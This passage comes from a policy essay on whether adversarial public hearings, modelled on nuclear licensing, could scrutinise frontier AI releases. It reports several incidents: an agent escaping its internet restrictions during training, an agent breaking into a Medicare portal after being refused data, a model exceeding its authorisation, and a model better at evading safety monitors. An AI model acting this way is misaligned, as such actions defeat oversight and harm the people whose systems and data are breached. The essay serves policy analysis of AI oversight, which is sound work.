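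OpenAI accepts some of this. On 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.) It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. These guidelines cover training, not deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By November the company said it had introduced safety cases. Kai Chen, its head of alignment research, has said that decisions about AI need evidence that outsiders "can examine" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). That would require developers to publish at least part of their safety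 cases.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI developers still have a lot to learn about safety cases from industries that have used them for decades. If they are right, early AI safety cases will be easy to criticise. That is a reason to let outsiders read them, but many of their contentions would probably expose poor drafting without revealing much about whether the system is dangerous.

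### The case against outside challenge

One objection is that challenges would punish candour. OpenAI announced the fall in Astra's monitorability in its main safety statement, probably in more detail than any law required. If every such admission led to a contention, developers would have a reason to test less and publish less. Robert Pollard thought the NRC's staff wrote their evaluations with similar caution. A regulator could prevent much of this by prescribing the tests and requiring developers to publish the results, but people would first have to agree on the tests.

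Another objection is that evaluators with inside access do the job better than challengers. In three weeks, METR and Redwood found things that no intervenor could have found from a system card. But they had that access because OpenAI agreed to it, and they accepted its limits on what they could publish. A tribunal could call evaluators like these as witnesses and let challengers question them.

The hardest problem is that experts disagree on how to measure the risk of frontier AI. At Indian Point, even the intervenors' expert accepted probabilistic risk assessment as the best method, so the parties could argue about its inputs. An AI tribunal would often have to conclude that nobody knows how likely a serious accident is. That conclusion would block the release if the developer bore the burden of proof, as applicants do before the NRC, and allow it if the challenger did. Legislators would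 need to assign the burden before the first hearing, because it would decide many of the cases.

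## Can hearings keep pace with frontier AI releases?

A nuclear plant takes years to build, so a hearing of several months can fit inside the schedule. AI developers replace their models much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of leader on its index of model capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead and the average gap between changes were both about seven weeks. The last column below shows how many changes would happen during each proceeding at that rate.

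| Proceeding | Duration | Changes of lead in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale, hearings | under 5 months | 3 |
| Windscale, call-in to final Commons vote | 14 months | 8 |
| Sizewell B, hearings | 26 months | 16 |
| Sizewell B, application to consent | 74 months | 45 |
| NRC standard or focused case, expected | 11 to 13.5 months | 7 to 8 |
| NRC expedited case, expected | under 6 months | under 4 |
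| GPT-6 Astra, public warning to first rollout | 27 days | fewer than 1 |

The NRC's times are forecasts for cases under its 2026 rule, as reported in the National Law Review. No case has yet finished under that rule. The NRC's March proposal gave a wider range of 8 to 14 months.

The 27 days run from 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, to the start of the rollout on 3 September. A petitioner before the NRC normally gets at least 60 days just to request a hearing. But OpenAI had been testing the model before it warned the public, so a hearing could have started earlier. Customers also keep using a model after a rival overtakes it, so a ruling after seven weeks could still matter.

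### Release dates that moved

Developers changed their own schedules several times in 2026. In August OpenAI took a two-week break from the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got round the restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. About a week later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

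A developer therefore chooses its release date and can withstand a delay of a few weeks. These cases are poor evidence that a developer would accept an 11-month delay. In each, the developer decided when to stop and restart, which is easier to accept than a delay whose length a tribunal controls. The August pause also ended in time for Astra's release on 3 September.

Delay costs an AI developer less than it cost the owners of Seabrook, because a developer can keep selling its previous model, while Seabrook's finished reactor earned nothing as interest piled up. But a reactor that opens two years late can still run for decades, while a model that comes out seven weeks late may already be second best. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident at OpenAI. A rule that delayed every developer equally would remove much of this penalty, at least among companies in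 the same country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that it needed to, but neither proposed giving outsiders a hearing.

### Hearings only above a danger threshold

A regulator could save hearings for the most dangerous models, much as the NRC's new rule sorts cases by how complicated they are. The NRC's fastest track covers, for example, a plant that has started measuring its output more precisely and so wants to run slightly closer to its limit. Few people would want a year-long hearing on such a request, and most AI releases would not need a hearing.

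The NRC can tell from an application which track it belongs on, but finding out whether a model has crossed a danger threshold requires tests that the developer usually designs and runs. On 1 September, two days before the rollout, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. If that finding had triggered a hearing, challengers would have had two days to prepare. The 7 August warning would have been a better trigger, but using it would penalize companies for warning early and reward them for testing late.

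A government institute could run the tests instead, or the law could use a cruder trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers would find that threshold hard to evade, but it is a rough guide to danger, and the leading models all exceed it. A capability threshold would have the same problem after a while, because every flagship model may cross it within a year of the first.

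### One hearing for a question that many models share

The precedent is the AEC's national hearing on emergency core cooling. The NRC's generic environmental findings for new reactors work in a similar way, but according to the National Law Review, an applicant can rely on a finding only if its reactor and site meet the assumptions behind it. The agency made no finding on two issues, both about electromagnetic fields, because it thought the science was too uncertain.

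Limits of this kind would suit AI. Suppose a generic hearing early in 2026 had decided that monitoring was an adequate safeguard if monitors caught at least 90 per cent of the misbehaviour that testers planted. GPT-5.6 Sol might have met that limit. Astra was better at evading monitors, so OpenAI would have had to show that Astra met it too. The hearing on Astra could then have dealt with only that question, and the contention against Astra would not have failed for lack of a legal standard.

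Generic hearings are slow, though. The core cooling case took 23 months from its opening to the commissioners' decision, enough time for the leading AI model to change about 14 times, and the AEC kept licensing plants in the meantime. A finding about how models behave could be out of date before publication. A mistaken finding could also stand for years, since later challengers could not reopen it. The regulator could reduce that danger by making each finding lapse after a year, or as soon as a test result fell outside the limits.

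Questions about how much risk people should tolerate go out of date much more slowly than findings about particular models. HSE's limits on nuclear risk stood for four years before it revised them. A generic hearing could decide how much risk is tolerable, who carries the burden of proof and which tests count, and leave the behaviour of particular models to shorter cases.

### Hearings alongside the testing

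Hearings under the NRC's new rule no longer wait for the staff's review, and the agency's general counsel said they would finish "at the same time or before" the review, according to The Vanguard USA.

To finish by Astra's rollout, a hearing of the length the NRC expects in a standard case would have had to open between mid-July and early October 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 around then, and it is hard to see what anyone could have usefully said about Astra at that point. The design at Sizewell kept changing during the inquiry, but it was a pressurised water reactor throughout. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a hearing that examines the model itself has to fit into the weeks of testing between training and release.

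An AI hearing would also have no public review running alongside it. An NRC intervenor can read the application and the staff's letters to the company during the review. To give challengers similar access, an AI developer would have to publish its test results as they came in or share them in confidence. Its lawyers would want to vet each result first, which would delay the results and might make them less frank.

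### A standing panel of challengers

A permanent panel of challengers could avoid most of the months that the NRC has spent on petitions and rulings on contentions. A levy on developers might pay for thirty engineers and security researchers with government clearance to read confidential material. A few of them would challenge each important model, without needing to show standing, raise money or find an expert.

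Nuclear licensing never had such a panel, but it had some of its elements, such as the counsel to the Sizewell inquiry and the paid critics of Gorleben. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is permanent and expert, but it advises the commissioners rather than opposing the applicant.

The NRC has moved to reduce the committee's role. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee will no longer automatically see licence renewal applications, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It will also lose its power to recommend a new safety rule and get an answer within 90 days, and its reviews will no longer cover emergency planning or physical security. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC says it is focusing the committee's expertise where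 it matters most. That may be so, but any government that pays a panel of challengers can narrow the panel's role in the same way when it becomes inconvenient.

The panel's members would also be people who could pass a security check and hoped to be appointed again. Juanita Ellis and the winegrowers of Wyhl would not have been among them. The panel could accept contentions from the public and take up the good ones, but an outsider with an unwelcome argument would depend on the members to argue it.

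### Hearings after release

Indian Point is the precedent for examining a system that is already in use. An AI tribunal could examine logs of what customers' copies of a model had done. Developers would have less reason to complain of delay because the model would stay on sale during the hearing. The tribunal could order a company to withdraw a model or restrict who used it. If the model ran only on the company's own servers, the order could take effect within hours. Anthropic's suspension of its most advanced models in June 2026, under government pressure, suggests this can be done.

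Such an order would be nearly useless against a model whose weights the developer had published, because anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them. It would also come too late to prevent any harm the model did in its first weeks. The Indian Point case is discouraging too, because it took more than five years and the agency that decided it had already let the plant keep running.

An AI case as slow as that would outlast dozens of leading models, so a ruling would have to apply to something that carries over between models, such as the company's monitoring system. The power to restrict use should probably also belong to someone who had no part in approving the release.

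### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's proposals in September began with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators avoid most of the timing problem because they are already in place when a model finishes training. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring after only three weeks at the company.

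Nuclear plants have had a version of embedded evaluators since the late 1970s, when the NRC began stationing its own inspectors at them. Even so, it took outsiders to expose the problem with the pipe supports at Comanche Peak. After the settlement there, CASE became something like an embedded evaluator too. It got the company to correct some faults, but when Ellis thought the plant was not ready to run, she could only ask the NRC to wait.

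Evaluators inside an AI company would be in much the same position unless the law gave them more power. They might find many problems and persuade the engineers to fix them, but the public would learn only what the company agreed to publish. Nobody would have to answer the evaluators' questions under oath or give reasons for overruling them. Evaluators are a good source of evidence for a hearing, but using them instead of one would require the public to trust people it did not choose and whose full reports it cannot read.

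### The Sydney hearing of October 2026

Australia questioned an AI company in public soon after an incident. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

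Australia's parliament had already set up a committee on AI in August. Its head called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* describes.

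The questioning on 6 October put some useful facts on record. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power now went into making its models behave as intended. The company had also told New South Wales about another hack the week before, this time within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

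On 12 October the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, recommending that the government place independent experts inside the leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent evaluation of their models or failing to report incidents (Mayger, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026). By 24 November, seven weeks after Kwon gave evidence, the committee had published its final report.

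Seven weeks is also how long the median leader lasted on Epoch's index. But the committee could work that fast because it did not have to decide anything about a particular model. Its members questioned a company's strategist about a breach he had already admitted, and no engineer had to defend a test result against an opposing expert. Almost 100 pages of the government's emails and text messages about the breach became public only on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was also accused of vetting the committee's letter of 12 October. A tribunal that had to rule against a government's wishes would need more protection from that government than this committee had.

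The final report goes further than the letter. The law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), says the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. It suggests companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Regulators could not use companies' mandatory incident reports to penalise them, but could still investigate independently. The committee also recommends licences for large data centres, with a role for local planning procedures. If the government agreed, a data centre's neighbours might have more say over its water supply than anyone outside the company would have over the models run there. Information Age expects the government's AI safety law in 2027.

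### Would a fast hearing have any content?

The best argument against all these designs is that a hearing quick enough for AI would leave out what made the nuclear hearings worth having. Ford and Kendall questioned witnesses for over 50 days and drew on 50,000 pages of documents. Parker's inquiry was fast by nuclear standards, and BNFL's cost figures came too late for cross-examination. At Sizewell C the inspectors ran out of time to resolve the water supply. If a hearing lasts only a few weeks, the side that already has the documents and the experts will nearly always win. A four-week hearing might also present a decision the company had already made as a finding of fact, which is what Brian Wynne thought the Windscale inquiry had done.

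But much of the time in nuclear cases was spent on steps that an AI hearing could shorten or skip, such as deciding whom to admit, waiting for the staff's review, and rebuilding physical structures. Some of the most useful evidence took very little time to get. Norman Lauben only had to raise his hand, and Parker got his air samples from Ravenglass in a month.

Tests on an AI model can be much quicker than that. The earlier contention about Astra was about how often OpenAI's monitors would miss a harmful action. A tribunal could order the company to plant 100 such actions and count how many the monitors caught. If the true catch rate were 90 per cent, the result would usually come within 6 points of it, and if it were 45 per cent, within 10, so the tribunal could easily tell the two apart. Showing that the monitors miss fewer than one action in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted actions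 without a miss, which a computer could probably run in days. The experts would still argue about whether planted misbehaviour resembles the real kind, but that is a fair subject for cross-examination and narrow enough for a hearing to finish.

A hearing in the 27 days before Astra's rollout might have gone like this. The company would file its safety case on the first day, and a standing panel would have five days to pick two or three claims to dispute. The tribunal would order tests, which would run until the eighteenth day, then spend three days questioning the engineers and the challengers' experts and the remaining days writing a ruling. Any figure the company produced after the tests ended would count against it unless it could explain the delay. Such a hearing could deal with the monitors, but not with whether anyone should build such models, the sort of question that Parker, Fox and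 Porter had months or years to consider.

A tribunal that ruled before release also could not count on insiders like Mark Walsh, who came forward years into the Comanche Peak case. An engineer with similar doubts about a model would have four weeks to hear about the case, decide to risk their career and find the challengers. Most would be too late, so the tribunal would need the power to reopen the case after release.
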